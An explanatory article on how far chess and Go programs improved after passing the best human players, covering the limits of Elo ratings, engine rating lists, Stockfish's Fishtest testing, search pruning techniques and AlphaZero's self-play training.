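# How far AI capability kept rising after passing the best humans

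## What it means for a machine to pass the best humans and keep improving

In chess, Go and several other tasks, computer programs passed the best humans years ago, and their developers kept improving them. How far the programs then improved, and whether their progress slowed at or soon after the human level, is evidence about whether the best human performance is near a natural limit or is just one of many levels that machines pass as they improve.

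Chess and Go, the two best-documented games, give different first impressions of how far machines have passed the best humans. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human, 2882, in May 2014. By July 2020 the strongest chess program was rated 3558 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about two points in a hundred games against the program. In Go, the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, started each game with two extra stones and beat the leading program, KataGo, by two games to one in July 2026, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

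One result looks like an enormous lead and the other like a modest one, but they use different measures that can't easily be converted into each other. Calling a machine "superhuman" therefore requires specifying the measure and the conditions. For example, a Go program can be superhuman in even games but lose to the same human when it gives them a two-stone handicap.

### The Elo scale

Most of the evidence from games comes as Elo ratings. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess official, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, and that results against other players reveal where that average lies. In its usual modern form the system rests on one formula:

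E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. For a lead of 44 points, 10^(−44/400) is 0.776, so E is 1/1.776, or 0.563.

| Rating lead (d) | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score | Points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.776 | 0.563 | about 56 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.760 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.909 | about 91 |
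| 800 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 99 |

The ratio of the stronger side's expected score to the weaker side's grows tenfold with every 400 points of rating gap, reaching 10 to 1 at 400 and 100 to 1 at 800. A draw counts as half a point, so expected score is not the same as the probability of winning. A player who scores 76 points in 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48.

After each event, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for top players. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 4.1 for a draw. Over many games, the ratings settle at values where actual scores match expected scores.

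This procedure does not fix a zero point, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating leaves every prediction the same. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, called the result an "open-ended floating scale" and kept 2000 as the mark of a strong amateur only because chess players already used it that way. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo describe an isolated region where every player is rated 200 points too low. The system works soundly there as long as nobody from outside comes to play.

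Chess programs form a rating pool that is nearly as isolated. A rating pool is a set of players whose games against one another determine their ratings, and only games between humans and machines can connect the computer list to the human one. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the number of notable human-machine games played under standard tournament conditions over forty years in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a program. The 676-point gap between Carlsen's record and the Swedish figure therefore includes an unknown error from aligning the two lists. That error doesn't affect gains within the computer list, because it cancels when one machine's rating is subtracted from another's.

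Equal steps in Elo also need not be equal steps in skill. A lead of 150 points predicts a score of about 70% anywhere on the scale, but *Sliding Scale Problems* (2018) points out that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner and comes close to deciding the game for Carlsen. Regan measured the effect by having the program Stockfish evaluate positions from human games and then checking how many points the players went on to score. Players rated in the 1600s needed an advantage roughly 60% larger, by Stockfish's evaluation, to reach the same expected score as players rated in the 2600s. The same improvement in position is therefore worth a different number of Elo points at different levels. A straight line on an Elo chart shows steady growth in the odds of beating earlier players, but does not show steady growth in knowledge of the game or in the quality of moves.

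Very large rating gaps are also hard to measure, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the rare games that the weaker side does not lose. If one program scores 99 out of 100 against another, the formula gives it a lead of 798 Elo points. A score of 99.5 would raise the lead to 920, and a perfect score would make it infinite. Between equal players, the same half-point would shift the estimate by about 3 Elo points. Elo's own printed table, which is rounded to whole percentages, lists every lead above 735 points as a certain win.

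Compilers of rating lists estimate large gaps between programs by adding smaller ones. Program A plays B, B plays C, and the two leads are summed. The total is reliable only if the Elo formula, which predicts scores from rating gaps, is accurate. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* tested the formula on about 2.1 million games between humans rated 2000 or more, and on nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2900. Across wide gaps, the weaker humans did somewhat better than the formula predicts, while the weaker programs did worse. In Berg's fitted model, a 3400-rated program playing white against a 3200-rated one scores as if it led by 319 points instead of 200. The general advantage of moving first explains only about 39 of the extra 119 points.

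Official human ratings also have problems. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, referred to an analysis of 53,305 tournaments in which results differed from FIDE's published probabilities, and FIDE compressed its whole scale in March 2024. Part of the mismatch arises because ratings are estimates. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, showed that noise in these estimates means that predicting results from them requires a different scale. Elo is still useful, but a change of 20 or 30 points deserves little weight, and a lead of 700 points is much less precise than it looks.

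### Winning a match and being stronger

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Six games are too few to show that the machine was stronger, though many accounts date the end of human supremacy to that match. If two equally strong players draw half their games, the one picked in advance will score 3½ or more out of six about 39% of the time. At the same draw rate, it takes about 125 games to distinguish a true lead of 44 rating points from chance, by the usual standard of two standard errors. No human champion has played close to that many games against one version of a program.

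The matches that followed fit a slower crossing. By Regan's tally, Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two shorter matches against programs in 2003. Hydra then took 5½ points out of 6 from the grandmaster Michael Adams in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. AI Impacts puts the crossing in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish computer list, above both Kasparov's record of 2851 and the 2882 that Carlsen set later. The computer and human rating lists are only loosely tied, so the date can't be more precise than "about 2006", but the matches and the ratings both support it.

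Programs passed the best human Go players a decade later, and the change took much less time. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, won its first three games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, and lost the fourth, as Fortune (2016) reported. That one win did not make Lee the stronger player, just as a single win over Kasparov would not have shown that Deep Blue was stronger. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

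Three games are an even smaller sample than six, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used an indirect argument. A new version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke in May. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the new one should win more than half. An 89% win rate corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points, so even if the May version had been 363 points weaker than Ke, the new one would have matched him. This assumes that Elo leads add up across humans and machines, which Berg's data cast some doubt on. But the margin for error is wide, and 2016 to 2017 is a safe date for when AI passed the best human Go players.

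### Four ways to measure progress beyond humans

Once no human can compete with a machine on even terms, there are four main ways to keep measuring its progress. The easiest is to rate machines against one another. Programs can play thousands of games under fixed conditions, which makes small improvements visible. But the ratings become less comparable to human ratings over time, and they measure only success against other programs, many of which share the same methods and weaknesses.

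Handicap games make it possible to measure the gap against human opponents again. The stronger side gives up pieces in chess or gives the opponent extra stones in Go, and the gap is the size of the handicap that makes the contest even. This is more intuitive than a rating difference, but the units are coarse, and as the pawn example shows, a fixed handicap is worth more against some players than others. Handicap games also test how well a program sets problems for a fallible opponent from a bad position, which is slightly different from ordinary strength.

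Perfect play provides a fixed standard of comparison, which Elo lacks. It never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Researchers have solved checkers, which is a draw if neither side errs. For chess, they have complete tables only for positions with up to seven pieces, and those tables take up 140 terabytes, according to Regan. Solving chess from a full board remains far out of reach, so for most of the game researchers can only estimate how far a player is from perfect play.

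Outside games, researchers usually measure AI capability with a fixed test that has an answer key. Humans and machines can take the same test, which makes it easy to tell when one passes the other. But the test can't show improvement beyond its maximum score, and if the answer key contains errors, the usable maximum is below 100%. An early example comes from chess. Around 1980, Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec composed a set of 24 positions, half tactical and half strategic, and gave it to players of every class. Scores ranged from 2 to 21 and closely followed the players' ratings. According to Regan, modern programs solve the tactical half instantly, so that half no longer separates a good program from a better one.

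### What the rival hypotheses predict

The debate over the human level is about the shape of the curve that plots capability against time, computing power or research effort. A bend in this curve is a lasting fall in the gain per year, or per doubling of computing power.

The human level itself might cause the bend. Programs that learn from human examples might run out of material, or designers might not know what to improve once they can no longer tell a good move from a better one. Progress should then slow close to the human record in each task, however far that record is from perfect play, and should slow less in systems that don't use human examples. Another possible cause is that sponsors lose interest after a famous victory. In that case, progress per year would fall while progress per unit of computing power continued as before, which is one reason to measure progress against both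 time and computing power.

If progress slows only near a task's ceiling, the human record should have no special effect. The timing of the slowdown would depend on headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. On tasks with little headroom, progress would slow soon after passing the best humans, which would make the human level look like the cause. Regan gives a reason to expect such a slowdown in chess ratings. If a top program could draw half its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, the perfect player would score at most 75% against it. That is a lead of 191 points, and no rating could ever be further above that program's. With draws in 84% of games, the highest share Berg found between equally rated programs, the limit would be 56 points. (A perfect opponent would presumably be harder to draw against than an equal one, so 56 is a low estimate.)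 Regan expects more room in Go, where games are long and a tiny margin separates a win from a loss. AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound for chess in 2020. The two positions are compatible, because a finite game must have a ceiling but nobody has located the one for chess.

A third possibility is that the bend comes only from the measurement. The machines keep improving, but the gains no longer show because draws reduce rating differences or the test has run out of hard questions. In that case, a harder test, or games from starting positions that are difficult to defend, should show the differences again. If the machines are close to perfect play, changing the test will not do this.

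Finally, capability may have risen at the same rate above the human record as below it over the range observed so far, though this cannot continue forever in a finite game. The result can also depend on whether gains are measured per year or per unit of computing power, because yearly gains can stay steady while the return on computing power falls if developers buy more of it every year. Different hypotheses may hold for different games, since chess programs could be nearing the limit of possible play while Go programs are still improving.

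## Chess engine rating lists before and after the human record

Chess programs, or engines, have an unusually long rating record because hobbyists began playing them against one another in the early 1980s. Three volunteer groups have produced most of the data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published ratings from 1984 until the end of 2023. CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament) started around 2006 and still test new engines every week. Only the Swedish list covers many years on both sides of the human record. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) charts the Swedish ratings, using figures up to 2019 that were copied by hand from a video.

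### How the testers produce a rating

The Swedish testers ran games at the pace of a human tournament. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves and an hour for the next 20, according to Haworth (2019). Two engines usually played a 40-game match. They could use their own opening books, calculate during the opponent's turn and learn from earlier games, all of which Schröder counted in the list's favour in *In case you missed it*. The Elo formula then gave each engine's rating from its score and its opponents' average rating.

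Games this long take weeks to accumulate, so a new leader's rating often depended on a few hundred. Stockfish 11's July 2020 rating of 3558 was based on only 330 games, with a 95% range from 3516 to 3606. The match results in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) show that it had not played any of the seven entries ranked just below it. A third of its games were against Vajolet2, an engine rated 259 points lower.

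CCRL and CEGT play faster games and many more of them. CCRL's main list allows 40 moves in 15 minutes. Its testers use their own computers and adjust the clock so that every engine gets as much computing as it would on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop chip from 2013. They measure each computer's speed by running Stockfish 10 on it (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). Engines may not think on the opponent's time, and they start from general opening books instead of their own. The blitz list alone covered 1.96 million games in May 2026 (CCRL, 2026). CEGT's 40-moves-in-20-minutes list had passed two million games by August 2025. Schüle (2025, *CEGT*) reported 1,500 games for one new engine version, which gave its rating a margin of error of 13 points either way.

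The overall level of ratings on each list is a convention, as on any Elo scale. In September 2026, Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, and 3829 on CCRL's list for Chess324, a related variant.

SSDF tried to give its ratings an absolute meaning. Its members arranged several hundred serious tournament games between computers and Swedish players and set the level of the list to match the results. In an account quoted in *Chess Tiger* (Laight, 1999), they conceded that such games became harder to arrange as the engines improved.

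SSDF ratings repeatedly came out too high. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six downward corrections between 1985 and 1989, the largest of about 70 points, and one of 100 points in 2000. Shortly before the 2000 correction, the engine Chess Tiger was rated 2696, a rating that only 11 humans exceeded. Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analysed 168 games from those years between engines and rated humans. The engines scored 64% against opponents with an average rating of 2419, the expected score for a player rated 2542. Some of these engines were older or ran on slower machines than Chess Tiger, so the comparison doesn't show that Chess Tiger's rating was 150 points too high, but a cut of 100 looks reasonable.

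The wiki lists no later correction, so the Swedish list was last known to be adjusted to human play when the best engines were still below the best humans. Every rating above that level comes from a chain of games between machines.

### Points per year on the Swedish list

The top engine's rating rose at the following pace. The 2020 figure is from July, and the others are from the end of each year.

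| Period | Top rating, start to end | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 1827 to 2418 | 591 | 49 |
| 1997–2006 | 2418 to 2902 | 484 | 54 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 656 | 49 |
| 2020–2023 | 3558 to 3586 | 28 | 8 |

The oldest figures are the least certain. The historical series gives Chess Tiger 2594 for 1999, so it includes the cut of 2000, but it is unclear whether the 1985 figure includes the cuts of the later 1980s. If it doesn't, the true gain in the first period was about 58 points a year. Either way, the pace changed little when engines passed the human record in 2006. It fell sharply in 2020, when the top rating was more than 600 points above that record.

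Progress after 2006 was uneven, however. The top rating rose from 2935 to 3238 in 2008 but was 3241 at the end of 2013. It then climbed 49 points a year until July 2020. Someone who looked at the list in 2013 could easily have concluded that chess engines had reached their limit, so the flat stretch after 2020 may not mean that they have reached it now.

Part of that flat stretch comes from the way new leaders enter the list. An engine with a lucky start is more likely to reach first place, and its rating tends to sink as it plays more games. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an engine that evaluates positions with a large neural network, entered at 3610 in May 2023 after 297 games, as *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) recorded. By the last list it had played 600 games and stood at 3586. Stockfish 11 had dropped to 3529 by then, according to Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*.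 With both engines measured on the same list, the gain since July 2020 is 57 points, or 16 a year. That is twice the figure in the table, but still only a third of the earlier pace. (Using 3529 for Stockfish 11 also lowers the rate for 2006–2020, from 49 to 46.)

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers a longer span and reports a lower average gain of 37.6 points a year, based on a straight line fitted to engine ratings from 1957 to 2019. The ratings come from games between humans and machines up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. The Swedish list also rose about 50 points a year before 2006, so its figure of 49 is not evidence that progress sped up once engines were superhuman. Progress does seem to have been slower in the early decades. AI Impacts found an estimate of about 800 for a 1957 engine, though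 without a traceable source, and a rise from there to 1827 in 1985 averages 37 points a year.

### Stockfish's own tests, and why they count pairs

With the Swedish list closed, the best-known recent figures come from Stockfish's developers, who test each release against an earlier one. They reported gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 (2024) over version 16, up to 46 for Stockfish 18 (January 2026) over version 17, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, released eight months later in September 2026, over version 18. Version 16 dates from June 2023, so the three gains total up to 136 points in a little over three years, or up to about 42 a year.

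The gains in those announcements are maximums, given as "up to" a number of points, and they tend to be smaller when measured elsewhere. For example, the team put Stockfish 15 ahead of version 14 by 36 points, but the two are 17 points apart on the final Swedish list. That list's margins of error are wide enough to allow either figure.

The developers also report results by game pair, which is two games from the same starting position with the engines swapping colours. An engine wins the pair if it scores more than one point out of two. If the starting position favours White so heavily that White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1 and neither engine benefits. Against their predecessors, Stockfish 17 won up to 4.5 times as many pairs as it lost, Stockfish 18 four times as many, and Stockfish 19 more than three times as many.

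The ratio of won to lost pairs is useful because level pairs don't affect it. If an engine wins 35% of pairs, loses about 9% and splits the rest, with every decisive pair ending 1½–½, it leads by about 46 Elo points. If different openings produce more level pairs, so that the engine wins 16%, loses 4% and splits 80%, it is still four times as likely to win a pair as to lose one, but its Elo lead falls to 21 points. Among engines that draw most of their games, Elo depends heavily on the choice of opening positions, while the ratio is less sensitive to it.

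### Distortions in the recent trend

SSDF moved to faster computers several times, from a 90 MHz Pentium in the 1990s to an eight-core Ryzen in 2017 (Sandin and Haworth, *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07*, 2019). Two of these moves fall between 2006 and 2020. In 2008, SSDF adopted a four-core machine at the same time as a much stronger engine, Rybka 3, joined the list. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, cites an estimate that the average engine gained about 120 points at that time. The jump on SSDF's list was larger than the jump on CCRL and CEGT, where the hardware had not changed, by roughly the same amount. For the 2017 move, the July 2020 list rates ten engines on both the old and the new machine. They rated 16 to 62 points higher on the new one, with an average gain of 39.

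The two moves to faster computers account for roughly 160 of the 656 points gained between 2006 and 2020. Without them, the pace is about 37 points a year instead of 49. But faster computers also raised the earlier rates. In July 2002 SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, wrote that several engines had become 50 to 100 points stronger in almost three years on the same hardware, according to ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002). That is roughly 17 to 34 points a year, while the top rating was rising by 55 a year. Software therefore seems to have improved at least as fast after engines passed the best humans as it did just before.

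After 2017 the Swedish testers kept the same processor, so the recent slope doesn't include gains from processor upgrades, as the older slopes did. This can't fully explain the slowdown, because the top rating rose from 3406 to 3573 on that processor between the end of 2017 and the end of 2020.

Engines that share methods also share weaknesses, so a version that fixes one of them will score better against related engines than against a different kind of opponent. Tomic (2000) made this argument about the whole Swedish list in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*. Engines of that period were all good at short-range tactics and poor at strategy, so an engine that calculated a little further beat other engines more reliably than it would have beaten humans. He suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with something between 200 and 300 for games between engines, which would shrink every rating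 gap by a quarter to a half. Milos's *In case you missed it* raised a similar objection to the first rating of Komodo 11, which came from 320 games against two of its earlier versions and a set of mostly older engines.

The best available measurement comes from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and Komodo developer. In the discussion of Schröder's *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), he reported testing engines rated from about 2000 Elo upwards against Lc0, which then differed sharply from most of them. The gaps between the engines shrank by about a third. He called the progress "real but overstated".

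This distortion exaggerates the slope, especially when a new version is tested against its predecessor. In *Chess324 Top 15 Round-Robin*, Modern Times tested Stockfish 18 in a field of 15 engines and found it about 15 points above version 17.1, which was itself about 17 points above version 17 on one of CEGT's lists. The two steps total 32 points, compared with the 46 that the developers reported, though the games were of different kinds, so the numbers can't strictly be added. But Kaufman's correction doesn't by itself create a slowdown, because it also applies to the gains of 2006–2020.

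The Modern Times results also show how draws hide improvement. Over 3,400 games, Stockfish 17.1 lost 111 and Stockfish 18 lost only 61, but both drew more than half their games and the rating rose by just 15 points.

CCRL's method of calculation makes this worse. It uses a program called BayesElo, while CEGT uses one called Ordo, which applies the ordinary Elo formula. Kaufman explained that BayesElo in effect counts each draw twice. A simplified example shows the consequence. An engine that wins 25 games, loses 5 and draws 70 scores 60%, which is a lead of 70 points. If each draw counts as two games, the score drops to 56% and the lead to 41. The compression was mild when draws were less common, but by 2021 Kaufman thought that it might be cutting the gains of new versions in half. (His own engine was among those affected.)

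Schröder checked this with the step from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12, which introduced NNUE, a small neural network for judging positions. The gain was 43 points on CCRL, 95 on CEGT and 116 on a third list, GRL, which also uses Ordo. Opponents and time limits differed between the lists, so BayesElo may not explain the entire gap, but the gap is in the direction Kaufman predicted.

The choice of list matters less over longer periods than it does for that one step. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks compared Spike 1.1, from 2006, with Stockfish 17, from 2024, each on a single processor. Stockfish was 950 points ahead on CCRL, and another tester put the gap at over 1,100 on CEGT. That is 53 points a year on CCRL and at least 61 on CEGT, at a fixed computing speed. Both rates overstate how quickly the best engines improved, because Spike, which had won an amateur championship, was not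 the strongest engine of its day.

Even with the ordinary Elo formula, gains shrink when engines have more time or more processors, because they draw more often. Between 2018 and 2021, the top rating rose by 226 points on CEGT's single-processor list but by 76 on the Swedish list, where engines had eight cores and hours to think. By December 2023, the top matches on the Swedish list were almost exactly level, with Stockfish 16 tying 20–20 against both Lc0 and Dragon, the successor to Komodo. Draws lower the recent rate of rating gains with or without BayesElo. They may also be a sign that engines are close to perfect play, in which case the slowdown is partly real.

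To get decisive games, many testers now use unbalanced openings, which give White an advantage near the border between a draw and a win. The stronger engine can then win as White and draw as Black. This makes rating gaps larger than in games from the normal starting position, so switching to these openings makes engines appear to improve faster.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online contest on powerful computers, uses selected openings of this kind. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish reached 3707 on TCEC's rating list in April 2025, while Stockfish 13, from February 2021, stood at 3522. That is a gain of about 45 points a year, over a period in which the Swedish list shows almost no progress. The two lists differ because TCEC's conditions bring out differences between engines, while draws hid most of those differences under the Swedish conditions.

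Even with the distortions in the ratings, engines appear to have improved at much the same rate in the first fourteen years after passing the best humans as in the years before. Since 2020, the distortions have been as large as the trend, so any rate from 16 to 45 points a year is defensible, depending on the conditions. Engines have clearly continued to improve, since each Stockfish release beats the last by a wide margin in game pairs.

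### The margin over the best humans

All these lists rank engines well, and all show that the best engines of each period beat those of a few years earlier. But two experienced testers disagreed about how far those engines are above the best humans. In the thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, Kai Laskos (2020) defended a rule of thumb that above about 2600, a gap of 300 points between engines is worth about 200 points on the human scale. By that rule, the 676 points between Carlsen's record and Stockfish 11 become about 450, and Carlsen could expect to score seven points in a hundred games instead of two.

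Kaufman had once used a similar rule but no longer believed that anyone could justify it. Testers around 1990 and 2000 did have to compress engine ratings to fit the human scale. But FIDE at one time gave no ratings below 2200, which squeezed human ratings together, and Kaufman suspected that this had caused the mismatch. By 2020 the minimum was 1000. He also knew of no recorded games between engines and humans rated much above 2800, so nobody could check whether an engine rated 3200 would score 91% against a player rated 2800.

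Kaufman's objection undermines the correction but doesn't support the uncorrected figure either. The choice of list makes an even larger difference. Stockfish 18's two CCRL ratings from September 2026 exceed Carlsen's 2882 by 947 and 1,211 points, and neither list includes any games played by humans.

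## How chess programs improved after they beat the best humans

A chess engine has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. For more than a decade after engines passed the best humans, developers mainly made the search more selective, refined a handwritten evaluation function, and tested their changes on an ever larger scale. In 2020 they began to replace that function with a neural network.

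### Search that skips most moves

The basic search method, alpha-beta, is decades older than superhuman chess programs. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers below are the evaluation function's scores for White, in pawns, after each reply.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
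| B | 2 | skipped | skipped | at most 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | skipped | at most 1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so move A is worth 3 to White. Black's first reply to move B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2 to White. That is less than A, so the program skips the other replies to B. It skips the third reply to move C for the same reason. It finds the best move after scoring six of the nine positions.

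Alpha-beta applies this rule at every level of a much deeper tree, and the skipping never changes the answer. It saves the most work when the program tries the best moves first. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so each extra half-move (one move by one side) multiplies the size of a full search by about 35. With good ordering, alpha-beta reduces the multiplier to about 6, as Regan explains. Looking 20 half-moves ahead still means examining 3.7 quadrillion positions at a multiplier of 6, compared with about a million at a multiplier of 2. To reach a multiplier of 2, a program has to skip moves without proof that they are bad.

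Null-move pruning relies on the fact that moving twice in a row is a huge advantage in chess. The program skips one side's turn, then searches the opponent's replies less deeply than usual, by two half-moves in the version Hyatt (1997) described. If the side that passed still scores high enough for a cut-off, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program stops searching that position. The exception is zugzwang, where every available move makes things worse. It occurs mostly in endgames, where programs can detect the risk and turn the pruning off. Null-move pruning arrived in the early 1990s and, according to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008), ended the dominance of programs that searched almost every move to the same depth.

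Late-move reductions work on the order in which a program tries its moves. It searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves turns out better than expected, the program searches it again to full depth. Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* gives the formula that the engine Ethereal uses for moves that don't capture anything:

reduction = 0.78 + ln(depth) × ln(move number) / 2.47

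With 20 half-moves still to search, the program searches the third move on its list about two half-moves less deeply and the twentieth about four. It can therefore overlook a strong but unlikely-looking move until it searches further. Regan credits null moves and late-move reductions with much of the progress in chess software, and says that reductions can bring the multiplier below 2.

Stockfish's developers measured how much each technique contributes by switching it off. VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, ran 60,000 fast games for each technique. Singular extensions, which look deeper when one move is much better than all the others, added about 60 Elo points. Razoring, an old shortcut for positions that look hopeless, added only 2. When VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, repeated the test, late-move reductions added about 200 points, as did a group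 of rules for skipping moves near the end of the search. Null-move pruning added about 40.

The techniques depend on one another, so these figures can't be added up. The gain from futility pruning, which abandons a line when the score is already far above the cut-off, rose from about 30 points to about 50 between the two sets of tests. Developers had adjusted the technique's thresholds but not its logic, and VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search.

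Later versions became even more selective. *Useful data*, a page from Stockfish's wiki, lists how many positions each version examined to reach a given depth from the start of the game. To reach 30 half-moves, Stockfish 9 needed 208 million positions and Stockfish 17 needed 6.3 million, which correspond to average multipliers of 1.89 and 1.68 per half-move. Stockfish 17 also skips more on the way to that depth, so examining 33 times fewer positions did not make it 33 times more efficient.

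### Testing changes worth one or two points

In the first years after engines passed the best humans, a single program could pull far ahead of its rivals. One poster in the discussion of Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* quoted ratings that put Rybka 1.2 ahead of its nearest rival by 118 points in 2006. Two years later, Rybka 3 gained 101 points over the previous version on the same number of processors.

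Most useful changes to Stockfish are tiny, so it takes many games to tell whether a change helps. An improvement of 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.3%. If half the games are drawn, the standard error of a 100-game match is about 25 Elo points, so a programmer who relied on such matches would be choosing among small changes almost at random. In 2013 Gary Linscott set up Fishtest, a system that sends each proposed change to volunteers' computers, which play the changed program against the current one.

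Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, for example that a change is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points. As results come in, Fishtest calculates

LLR = ln [ P(results if the gain is 2) / P(results if the gain is 0) ]

The change passes if this log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94; otherwise the games continue. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 19, or 0.95/0.05, and it allows about a 5% chance of accepting a change worth nothing and about a 5% chance of rejecting one worth 2 points. Tests of very good and very bad changes finish quickly, and Fishtest spends most of its games on close calls. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, these point values are in "normalized Elo", a unit that makes the expected length of a test independent of how often the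 engines draw.

A change that passes in fast games must pass again in slower ones, often against stricter bounds. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing each test, about one in 400 will pass both.

Counting results by game pair saves a lot of computing. In the November 2025 tests in *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), a new network won 365 more games than it lost over 63,424 fast games, a gain of about 2 Elo points. The standard error of that estimate is 0.7 points when the games are counted as pairs and 1.0 when they are counted separately, so Fishtest would need nearly twice as many games to get the same precision without pairing.

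Fishtest also tunes the numbers inside the program, such as the thresholds for skipping a move. It changes many numbers at once by small random amounts, plays games with the altered settings, and moves all the numbers slightly towards the settings that scored better. All this takes a lot of hardware. In 2019 a volunteer, Bojun Guo, connected a whole data centre, and Fishtest peaked at 17,466 processor cores and 25,600 games a minute, according to Stockfish's developers.

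Hair measured how Stockfish's small gains added up. He took 57 versions, a mix of near-monthly snapshots and official releases, and had each pair play 100 games. Between February 2013 and December 2016 the program's rating rose 470 points, or about 10 a month. The largest rise between consecutive monthly snapshots was 43 points, and in several months the rating fell slightly. Testing Stockfish only against other versions of itself exaggerates the total gain, but it should not make a few large jumps look like a steady climb.

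Fishtest largely avoids the suspected problem that designers of superhuman programs can't tell a good move from a better one. Developers still need ideas for changes, but they don't have to judge the resulting moves, because game results determine whether a change stays. This works as well at a rating of 3500 as it did at 2500, unless the engines draw so often that differences between versions no longer show.

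### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, an engine with a very different design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with the rules of chess and random play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the strongest earlier programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) had all used alpha-beta search with rules specific to their game.

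AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search builds a tree one line at a time. From the current position, it follows moves that have a high probability, have led to good results so far, or have rarely been tried, until it reaches a new position. The network scores this position, and the program includes the score in the running average for every move that led there. After many passes, the program generally plays the move it has visited most often.

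The same search supplies the training material. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move is strong and spends 70% of its visits on it. Training pushes the network's probability towards 70%, so that next time it suggests immediately what it previously took a search to discover. Training also pushes the estimated result of each position towards the actual result of the game. It minimises

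l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is its share of the search's visits and p is the probability the network gives it. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. Training uses no human games. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better examples for the next round of training.

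DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training, in tests at one second per move. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that the full training run took nine hours and used about 44 million games.

In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000, but AlphaZero's trained network made up for a search nearly 900 times slower.

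Critics objected to the conditions. Stockfish 8 was a year old and had no opening book. The fixed minute per move prevented it from spending extra time on difficult decisions. It also had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, though it was running 64 threads (parallel searches). The two programs used different kinds of chips, so there was no obvious way to give them equal computing power.

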